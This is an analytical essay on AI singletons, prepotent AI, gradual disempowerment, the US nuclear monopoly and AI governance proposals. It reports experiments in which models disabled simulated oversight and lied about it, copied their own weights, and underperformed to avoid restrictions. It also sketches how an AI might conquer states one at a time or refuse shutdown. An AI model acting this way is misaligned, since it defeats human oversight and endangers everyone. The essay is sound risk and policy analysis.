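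AI systems that come to share values are a doubtful example of a singleton forming without a prior decisive advantage, because they might gain that advantage at the moment they begin to act as a group. The advantage and the singleton would then arrive together, and whether to call the advantage "prior" is mostly a matter of wording.

An AI can be unstoppable without being able to rule. Self-copying machines that overran the Earth would be prepotent, but they might be no more able to govern than a virus is. Two prepotent AIs could also keep each other from dominating the world, even though people could stop neither of them.

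### A dictator with obedient AI

A dictator might have an AI that designs weapons, breaks into foreign networks and commands an army of robots. If this is enough to defeat every other state, the dictator has a decisive strategic advantage. If he then controls the whole world's taxes and territory and can put down any revolt, he has a world dictatorship, which Bostrom lists as a possible singleton.

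Obedient AI would make a ruler safer at home. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and those people could refuse an order. Robots that always obeyed would remove this check on the ruler's power.

The AI would still not be prepotent. Critch and Krueger's test is whether humanity could stop the technology if everyone, including the dictator, agreed to stop it. Here they could, because the AI would stand down if the dictator told it to.

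This may be little comfort to everyone else, who could not stop the AI even if they all agreed. Critch and Krueger define prepotence "relative to humanity", but one could apply the same test to a smaller group, and the dictator's AI would be prepotent relative to his subjects. They would still have options that people facing a fully prepotent AI would lack. They might persuade the dictator, bribe him, or get help from an aide who knows the shutdown code.

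These options require someone the AI obeys. The dictator might die without naming a successor, or he might order the AI to ignore all later orders, as in MacAskill's example of an AGI that enforces a constitution forever. In either case, the AI would become prepotent without gaining any new ability, because the last person who could stop it would no longer be able to.

A benevolent AI could still be prepotent. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* predicts that the future will be valuable if the winning AI serves either a reasonably selfless person or the collective interest of humanity. An AI that obeyed a selfless person would not be prepotent, but one that acted on its own understanding of humanity's interest might refuse an order to shut down because it thought the order was a mistake.

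### Many AI systems and no dominant actor

Critch's production web transforms the Earth and escapes human control, although no company or state in it dominates the others. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the story in several versions, all of which end in human extinction. In one, companies automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies and their banks, but some countries relax their rules to attract business. Stricter countries then have to relax theirs or lose influence.

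Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when someone drops out, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will catch up, because the group keeps heading for the restaurant. In the production web, competition keeps the process going. A company may lead its industry for a while, but its lead is not decisive, because others would replace it if it failed or held back.

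Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the way people might lose influence without any AI seeking power or any group planning a takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems could not function without people. In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their wages and, unless someone redistributed the proceeds, much of their influence over what companies produce.

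Governments would also need people less. States that live on oil revenue can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Culture has had a different safeguard, which is that beliefs that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities. AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs without human followers.

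Kulveit and colleagues argue that one part of society might not be able to protect the others. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make them harder to regulate.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A prepotent AI economy could produce either and still be survivable.

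But gradual disempowerment would begin without prepotent AI. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but most of the obstacles they describe come from competition. A company that keeps human managers loses business, and a state that keeps human soldiers falls behind its rivals. These pressures would largely disappear if everyone agreed to stop, so for a long time the process would fail the unanimity test, as climate change does. The AI systems would become prepotent only when even presidents, generals and company owners acting together could no longer stop them.

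*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a related distinction between two paths to catastrophe. On the decisive path, a sudden, large-scale event causes extinction or permanent decline. On the accumulative path, smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The paper illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040, in which AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

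Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" to describe how suddenly a catastrophe happens, whereas in Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" it describes an actor's strength relative to its rivals. An actor could build up such an advantage over many years. A sudden catastrophe could leave nobody in charge, as it would if self-copying machines escaped by accident.

An accumulative collapse might not involve prepotent AI either. Until the final shock, people could repair the power grids and restrict the laboratories if they all agreed on the danger. After the collapse, the damage would be permanent, but many of the AI systems that caused it might have stopped working for lack of electricity. Critch and Krueger's definition concerns whether people can stop or reverse a technology's impact, so it could cover this case if the damage were great enough, but the case is far from their picture of an expanding machine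 economy.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios of both kinds are unlikely to unfold as described because they leave out organized resistance. In these scenarios, he argues, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Customers who believe that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation that AI will soon take over could cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before any AI is able to take over.

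This is a good reason to doubt that people would give up control quietly, but it doesn't show that they would keep it. The scenarios also contain more opposition than Jedlička suggests. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it, and allows for partial recoveries. In one of Critch's stories, people ask governments to shut the companies down, but it is too late to do so without a civil war.

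Resistance might also lead to a different combination. If a government used AI to crush a revolt and then turned the same systems on its neighbors, a gradual loss of influence could end with one actor holding a decisive advantage. Jedlička expects such paths to branch, reverse or change abruptly.

### A world republic formed by treaty

States could form a singleton without any of them first gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose they all sign a treaty that creates a democratic world republic, hand over their weapons to it, and give it the power to collect taxes and settle borders. The republic could be a singleton even if it used no AI, and its citizens could dissolve it if they all wanted to.

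Once it existed, the republic would be stronger than any member that tried to leave. In that sense it would have a decisive advantage, but it would have gained that advantage by becoming a singleton.

Whether a singleton forms before or after superintelligence arrives could affect who benefits. Bostrom imagines a state or small elite that gains superintelligence first and uses it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources. That group might then form its own singleton. If the world had already formed one, he writes, the benefits might have been shared more equally.

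A treaty can create a singleton without a decisive strategic advantage only if every power strong enough to resist consents, so the main difficulty is with states that refuse to join. A republic of 190 countries would not be a singleton if three nuclear powers stayed outside it. The members could try to make joining more attractive than staying out, much as the followers of Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code favor one another. If that failed, they would have to force the others to join, which would require a decisive strategic advantage.

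### An AI that faces a divided humanity

An AI could have a decisive strategic advantage without being prepotent. The advantage depends on how well its rivals actually work together, so the AI might be able to conquer the world as it is, even though people could stop it if they all agreed to.

An example shows how such an AI might become unstoppable. Suppose there are ten states, each with a strength of 1, and an AI with a strength of 4. The AI can defeat any one state but would lose to all ten together. If it conquers them one at a time and adds each state's strength to its own, after three victories it is as strong as the remaining seven combined. After the fourth, it has a strength of 8, and the remaining six states, with a combined strength of 6, can no longer stop it by uniting.

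The example assumes that the AI loses nothing by conquest, which is rarely true for people. *Paths to singleton* points out that war is expensive and that the most important resource in a conquered country is often its people, and enslaving them destroys much of their value. War might be much less expensive for an AI far stronger than each of its rivals. It could also copy itself to make use of whatever it captured.

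The AI might also gain strength by recruiting people, as the Spanish did in the Americas. A participant in Grace's reading group noted that local rebels joined the Spanish because they wrongly believed they would keep a privileged position after the war. An AI could offer each country a similar bargain.

Whether such an AI became prepotent would depend on where its strength came from. If it relied on human allies, it would lose that strength once everyone agreed to oppose it. But if it had captured factories and robots that could work without people, such an agreement might come too late to stop it.

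An AI that stayed in power by breaking up every alliance against it would be prepotent only on the looser reading of the unanimity test, under which people merely have to want it gone. It could be a singleton on either reading, because it could prevent threats to its rule.

### Would the holder of a decisive advantage form a singleton?

An actor with a decisive advantage doesn't have to use it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form a singleton, because much of what restrains people would restrain an AI less. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on his chapter, describes three such restraints: aversion to risk, internal division and cost.

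Most people would not bet everything they own for an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory to gain a little more, but an AI might value resources differently. Suppose an actor controls a share *s* of the world's resources and can try to seize the rest, gaining everything with probability *p* and otherwise losing everything. If the value it places on resources is proportional to their amount, the attempt is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *s*. If extra resources matter less the more it has, so that value rises only with the square root of the amount, *p* must be greater than √*s*. An actor with a quarter of the world's resources would need better than a 25% chance in the first case and 50% in the second.

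But an AI need not be reckless, since its attitude to risk would depend on how its developers trained it. Wu adds that an AI with several goals might find a better way to achieve them than taking over the world.

A winning coalition of people can split, as in Forethought's example of the 51 partners. An AI whose parts all had the same goals would not have this problem unless its copies later developed different goals.

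Of the restraints on using a decisive advantage, the death and damage it would cause depends least on whether the actor is human. The article describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country by flipping a switch, without killing anyone or damaging anything. A human government with this ability would have much less reason to hold back than one that had to bomb cities. Obedient AI would also make internal disunity less of a problem, since the government would need fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate. Little except caution and conscience might restrain a ruler with such a weapon.

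An AI with unselfish goals could still want a singleton. A participant in Grace's reading group pointed out that an AI that only wanted to prevent murder, torture or the destruction of society could do so more easily if it kept ultimate control.

Even an AI that wanted to form a singleton would have to act in time. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, considers the argument that the first power-seeking AGI would stop others from becoming as powerful, provided it gained power before a second one could defend itself. It warns that this argument is still too vague, because the argument doesn't specify how many factors matter or how they combine.

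### The American nuclear monopoly

The best-known historical test of whether a leader would press its advantage ran from August 1945 to August 1949. The historian Gordin (2010) calls these years the atomic monopoly, the only period when just one country could use nuclear weapons. That country, the United States, did not conquer the Soviet Union or form a world government.

Some prominent people wanted the United States to do more with its nuclear monopoly. According to Dialogue Review, the mathematician John von Neumann advocated preventive nuclear war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, supported it at times. One option was to build up the American arsenal, threaten the Soviet Union, and attack if the threat failed. Another was to use the monopoly to create a world government that would stop anyone else from building the bomb.

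All three of Bostrom's restraints can help explain why the United States held back. An attack might have failed and started another war in Europe. The American government also did not act as a single agent with a plan, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that its nuclear policy was often muddled, short-term and shaped by domestic politics. Finally, bombing some 20 Soviet cities would have caused immense death and suffering. A participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, suspects that the United States had a decisive advantage but did not use it because killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable.

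A simpler explanation is that the advantage was not decisive. In Grace's reading group, one participant argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few weapons and built more while the Soviet Union was recovering. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Without long-range missiles, the United States would have had to send bombers through strong air defenses, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Wu also thinks the gap between the two countries was too small for the United States to dominate.

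The two sides may be answering different questions. Destroying the Soviet bomb program would have required much less than ruling the world. The United States might have been able to delay or prevent a Soviet bomb without being able to occupy and govern the Soviet Union, let alone the rest of the world. That would meet the looser standard of stopping a rival's progress, at least for a time, but not Bostrom's standard of complete world domination. Grace adds that even if the United States could have dominated the world, it already made up a large part of it. A small group with the same weapon would have found world domination much harder.

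American leaders also didn't know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon* describes how scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. If American leaders had known the monopoly would end in 1949, they could have kept building weapons and made their decision at the last moment. If they expected it to last much longer, they would have had little reason to hurry and might have found that their chance had passed.

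The United States also considered giving up the monopoly. In March 1946, a government committee advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts proposed international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a modified version to the United Nations that June. The Baruch Plan would have barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. According to *The failed plan to centralize the nukes*, the United States would have given up its own weapons once the controls were in place.

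The Soviet Union made a counterproposal a few days later, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Dialogue Review attributes the failure to Stalin's realization that America's allies could outvote him. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, including mutual mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. They also report that the American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946, around the time Baruch presented the plan.

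Even if the plan had succeeded, it would not have created a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because the new agency would have controlled atomic energy but not taxes or territory in general. But the plan does show that an actor with a large lead can offer to trade it for shared control, and why a rival might refuse. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its chance to build a bomb, while the United States would have kept the knowledge of how to make one.

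The US nuclear monopoly is therefore weak evidence about what the holder of a decisive advantage would do. If the United States could not have won, we can infer little from its restraint about how it would have behaved if victory had been certain. Its leaders also had no way to disarm the Soviet Union without killing enormous numbers of people, whereas a future AI might provide one.

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. Additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack, so the Soviet Union could end the American advantage without matching the American arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop adding to a state's power. A country that had fallen behind might have to keep improving its AI just to avoid being dominated, and the leader could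 have more than one chance to decide whether to act.

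## What should governance do about AI that could not be stopped once deployed?

Any agreement about a prepotent AI has to come before it is deployed, because nobody can take back the deployment, even if everyone later agrees that it was a mistake. A country that declines to use a decisive advantage can still change its mind later. Governments have regulated many technologies only after people were already using them. They let people drive cars for decades, saw how passengers died, and then required seat belts. That approach works only while people can still change a product or withdraw it.

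A team that deployed a prepotent AI with good intentions, such as ending poverty, would have as little power to correct a mistake as a team that deployed one to win a war.

### What counts as deployment?

Critch and Krueger don't treat researchers' experiments on a dangerous system behind security measures as deployment. But long before a company sells access to an AI, it might use the AI to write its software, run its data centers and help design the AI's successor. People's ability to stop such a system doesn't depend on whether it has customers, so rules on unstoppable AI should treat extensive use inside a company as deployment.

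This kind of use is already common. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September 2026 at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its AI research and development.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deployment more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, but it regulates internal use separately. Large developers must have a plan for the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company, and must normally send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps companies comply with the AI Act, applies both before and after a model reaches the market.

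### Five ways to deploy an unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger sort the ways people might deploy an unsurvivable AI into five errors, according to what the developers knew and wanted, and describe in general terms what would prevent each one. The table matches the errors with measures governments could take.

| Error | What goes wrong | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated development | No single team builds the system, so nobody checks the whole | A public body assesses what available algorithms, hardware and AI systems could do in combination |
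| Unrecognized prepotence | The developers don't realize that people will be unable to stop the system | Independent experts test the system before use and keep testing it afterward |
| Unrecognized misalignment | The developers know that nobody could stop the system but wrongly believe it is safe | Developers may not deploy the system unless outside experts accept the evidence that it is safe |
| Involuntary deployment | The developers know the danger but fail to contain the system | Security rules protect against accidents, theft and escape |
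| Voluntary deployment | The developers release the system despite the danger | Governments control access to chips and powerful models, and punish violations |

Uncoordinated development is especially hard to regulate because every developer could test its own product honestly and find it harmless. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own incentives and the danger comes from the total. They warn that public algorithms and hardware could build up as "AI pollution" and together make an unsurvivable system possible. An economy of autonomous corporations would be another example, since nobody would be responsible for the whole.

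Governments could also make people better able to stop AI. Whether a system is prepotent depends on people's capabilities as well as its own, so requiring food and power supplies to be able to run without AI could keep some systems stoppable.

Regulators would have to test a system more than once to catch unrecognized prepotence, since the system might become prepotent after passing its first test. A system might also appear weaker than it is, even without any intention to deceive. If developers withdraw every system that displays a dangerous ability, some of the remaining systems may have the ability but not display it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

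The mistake well-meaning developers are most likely to make is failing to recognize that their AI is misaligned. In Critch and Krueger's example, a team knows or suspects that its AI is prepotent and deploys it to improve the world permanently. The only safeguard is then the team's confidence that the AI is aligned, so the team should not decide alone whether to deploy it.

A system could be deployed involuntarily if an employee released it by accident, hackers stole it, soldiers seized it, or a running copy escaped on its own. Secure storage helps against theft, but a system already in use also needs limits on what it can do. Bengio and colleagues name three things that matter here: how critical the systems are that an AI works with, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot, for instance, has fewer opportunities to copy itself than an AI with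 access to cloud computing.

Testing rules do little to stop people who intend to ignore them. Critch and Krueger suggest that someone might deploy an unsurvivable AI out of indifference to human survival, in the mistaken hope of using it to threaten an enemy, or because of a confused moral argument, possibly one supplied by an AI. The most useful measures against such people deny them the necessary chips and models.

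### Why many parties need a say

Critch and Krueger doubt that one team would remain the only one with a powerful AI for long. Their "multiplicity thesis" is that once one person or organization can effectively delegate work to a powerful AI system, others will soon have reasons to seek a share of control or to build their own. Outsiders will want a say in such an influential system. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they didn't expect to succeed and never settled the question. They can also make money by selling copies, and rival researchers will try to reproduce what they have seen.

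A safety method that only makes one AI obey one owner therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved. Suppose ten developers each have a potentially prepotent system, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each can deploy alone, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 40%. If each must also convince two outside reviewers, who each have the same independent chance of error, it falls to about 0.1%. Real reviewers would do worse because they would rely on many of the same tests and could all miss the same flaw.

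The example also shows that shared oversight reduces this risk only if each party can block deployment. If each new party could approve deployment on its own, adding parties would increase the risk.

Critch and Krueger don't predict whether ordinary diplomacy will be enough to manage these risks when the time comes, but they think it wise to prepare for the possibility that it won't. In one encouraging precedent, countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But in the First World War, armies used machine guns and poison gas before their commanders had worked out tactics suited to them. And in May 2010, the trading programs of competing firms contributed to the "flash crash", a sudden, unplanned plunge in the US stock market.

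The Montreal Protocol also offers limited reassurance, because countries had years to respond after the harm began and would not have that time with a prepotent AI. The first such system might even arrive before anyone could copy it or negotiate over it, so shared oversight would have to exist already.

### How do official definitions of "loss of control" compare?

Official documents usually call this danger "loss of control". Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the concept appears in SB 53, the EU Code and a bill in the US Senate. None of the main definitions matches prepotence exactly.

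The EU Code's definition of loss of control concerns humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that companies must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

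The EU definition has no minimum scale, so it would cover a model that resisted shutdown on one company's servers, even if engineers could still stop it by cutting the power. But it concerns control over a model, while prepotence concerns the impact of a technology. An AI might design simple machines that copy themselves across the Earth. People could then switch off the AI without stopping the machines, so the technology would be prepotent even though its makers had never lost control of the model.

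The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". "Extremely costly" covers a case that Critch and Krueger leave unclear, in which people could stop an AI only by sacrificing much of humanity. Only cases where regaining control is "impossible" come close to prepotence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

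This definition also covers an AI that hides copies of itself around the internet but does little with them. Such an AI would not be prepotent because it would not transform the Earth. The definition excludes fast-copying machines with only narrow skills, since they are not general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on AI that actively undermines control, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes cases in which people passively give control away, as they might in the early stages of Critch's production web.

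AGORA's text of SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for harm. A "catastrophic risk" includes the risk that a model will evade its developer's or user's control and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a loss of control causes death or injury, the developer must report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger. Developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt.

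But the law could miss a prepotent economy that grew out of thousands of small changes, because there might be no single incident to report. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activities of the federal government. A prepotent AI that treated everyone well would cause no reportable incident.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader definition of loss of control. People are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so they can lose control because AI disrupts their lives, even if no AI gains it. Chin and colleagues agree with Critch and Krueger that the danger does not require superintelligence. But some loss of control in this broader sense has long been possible, so the term is too broad to mark a point of no return.

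The official definitions are more useful than prepotence for early warnings because they cover failures from which people can recover and learn, but prepotence is better for defining what nobody should be allowed to deploy.

### Could tests show that a system is near the threshold?

The *International AI Safety Report* found in February 2026 that AI could not yet cause humanity to lose control, but it also reported early signs of the necessary abilities. In laboratory experiments, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what it had been told were its own code and weights. But AI agents failed at long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. Some of this is out of date, since OpenAI's models carried out long attacks on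 a simulated network without human help in the December 2026 hacking tests.

The *Singapore Consensus*, published in August, repeats the finding that current abilities are insufficient, but cites the *International AI Safety Report* as its source, so it is not independent support. It also notes that researchers have mostly tested abilities separately, and that such tests do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

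In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of this evidence by reviewing 19 studies of eight properties, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in real use.

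The review's overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. Deception had the broadest support, while the two studies of replication had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the systems of late 2026.

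The reviews disagree about whether models can recognize when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognize test prompts. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for the broader property of situational awareness as "weakly implausible", partly because a model might answer questions about itself from memorized text. The dispute matters less for regulation than for understanding how models work, because if a model behaves differently in tests for any reason, its test results are a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere.

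Better tests would help, but Uuk and colleagues suspect that tests can't responsibly be made fully realistic. To be certain whether an AI could spread until no one could stop it, someone would have to let it try. Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to say what level of ability should trigger mandatory safeguards, and that abilities may combine in ways researchers don't yet understand. Prepotence is even harder to test for, because it also depends on human defenses and on what other AI systems are doing.

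Tests can therefore provide evidence of danger and sometimes show that a system lacks an essential ability, but they cannot currently show that a highly capable system is just below the threshold. A cautious limit would have to be well below the suspected danger, so it would forbid some harmless systems. The benefits of those systems would be lost, and people might also stop listening to alarms, which Critch and Krueger warn could happen if too many turn out to be unreasonable.

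### An agreement to postpone superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), proposes a limit of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Inspectors would monitor runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would be strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the limit, but people could keep using existing models.

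To enforce the limit, governments would locate the world's AI chips. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

The agreement would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have taken 243 times (3⁵) as much computing at the start, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than twice California's threshold for a frontier model. If research continued, the limit would have to keep falling, until inspectors had to monitor ordinary home computers.

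Checking what people research is harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how such checks might work but leaves open which research the agreement should ban.

Members would pressure violators through diplomacy and sanctions, and could disrupt a dangerous project if those failed. The halt might last decades. Conditions for ending it could include years of success in solving alignment problems, expert consensus on the methods, and a single development project under global monitoring.

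This plan targets superintelligence rather than prepotence. It would block many routes to a prepotent AI, but companies could still spread existing models through the economy until people could no longer do without them. The plan also depends on acting early. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. Anthropic estimates that AI leads a quarter of its research, so this point may be close.

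### The Manchester Compact

The UK's proposal is less demanding. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He said AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Burnham wants to make this the basis of a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

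Taken literally, the principle would rule out every prepotent AI, including a benevolent one, but not a dictator's obedient AI, because a human would still control it. The proposed measures are weaker than the principle. Incident reports could help governments learn from near misses, but a report that a prepotent AI was already running would come too late to stop it. Independent checks could prevent its deployment only if a project that failed one could be stopped.

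The G20 moved in another direction in September 2026, when its members, including China and Russia, endorsed an American framework for light AI regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) adds that the members preferred existing regulators to new ones for AI. Rival powers can evidently endorse the same document on AI, but they have not yet shown that they would accept one that restricts them.

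The compact could still be a step toward a stricter agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for their full plan and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### A ban or safe development?

One argument for banning prepotent AI is that people can benefit from AI without it. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take the risk instead of building highly beneficial systems that people can still stop. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, an estimate many experts consider reasonable, is far more than governments tolerate from nuclear power. Governments can also lift a ban that proves unnecessary, but they can't reverse the deployment of a prepotent AI.

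The main objection is that a ban might stop only the people who obey it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They acknowledge that even with enforcement, leaders who feared a secret project might one day have to decide whether to abandon the agreement. Preventing such projects would also require a very powerful enforcing body.

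Supporters of safe development hope to make very powerful AI trustworthy before anyone careless builds it. If they succeeded, the benefits could be enormous, and Critch and Krueger note that safe AI might help prevent other catastrophes. AI might also do much of the safety research. A former team at OpenAI pursued this approach, and a team at Anthropic is pursuing it now. Scher and colleagues concede that it might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today.

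Safe development has to succeed before anyone can be sure that it has. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem of making AI safe, and stronger ones may be dangerous before they solve it. The leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in a letter to Burnham, quoted by Faisal, that nobody knows how to ensure that a model always does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

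For now, a rule that developers must prove a potentially prepotent AI safe before deploying it would in effect be a ban, because nobody could meet it. People on both sides could support that rule while disagreeing about how much research to allow in the meantime.

Fear that someone else will go first is also a weaker reason to deploy a prepotent AI than to seek a decisive advantage. A state that won a race to deploy a prepotent AI would gain, at most, some influence over a system it could no longer stop. A government would still have a reason to race, though, if it mistook such an AI for a weapon it could control.

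## What should governance do about a race for a decisive advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage, unlike an AI that nobody could stop, would be valuable to the state or company that gained it. Rivals therefore have a reason to race for it, even if no lead in AI could ever be decisive, because governments act on what they believe and on what they think their rivals believe. If China's leaders expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the world, the United States would have to prepare for China to race, whether or not that expectation was correct.

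Many American statements assume that the race is real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that America "must win the AI race with China".

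The evidence that China is racing is weaker. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has not always acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But China might start racing if it came to believe the United States already was.

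### The dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues warn that a state racing for a decisive advantage could be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. Being overtaken is the most familiar danger, since at most one side can win. A government that started a race and lost would have helped cause the outcome it feared.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Armed forces that hand more decisions to AI leave their leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear state that was falling behind might automate the decision to launch. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two states could disagree about which was stronger and both go to war expecting to win. One of them might overestimate its strength because it did not know that the other had already hacked its networks.

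A state might also attack to keep a rival's lead from becoming decisive. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, because officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to strike a nuclear power over what looked like harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Officials' disbelief therefore can't be relied on to prevent an attack. They would have to take superintelligence seriously before they would negotiate limits on it, but doing so would also give them more reason to consider an attack.

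Losing control of the AI would harm the winner of the race as well as the loser. A race leaves less time and money for safety research and makes it harder for Chinese and American researchers to work together. The least cautious project may also determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

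In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a chance of disaster above 10% to avoid losing, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" treated defeat as worse than nuclear war. By contrast, they recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere.

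### When would self-interest favor stopping?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that racing to build superintelligence is not always a state's best choice. Critics of a moratorium often argue that it is, whatever the state's rival does. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of reaching superintelligence first, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI. Pausing removes that risk.

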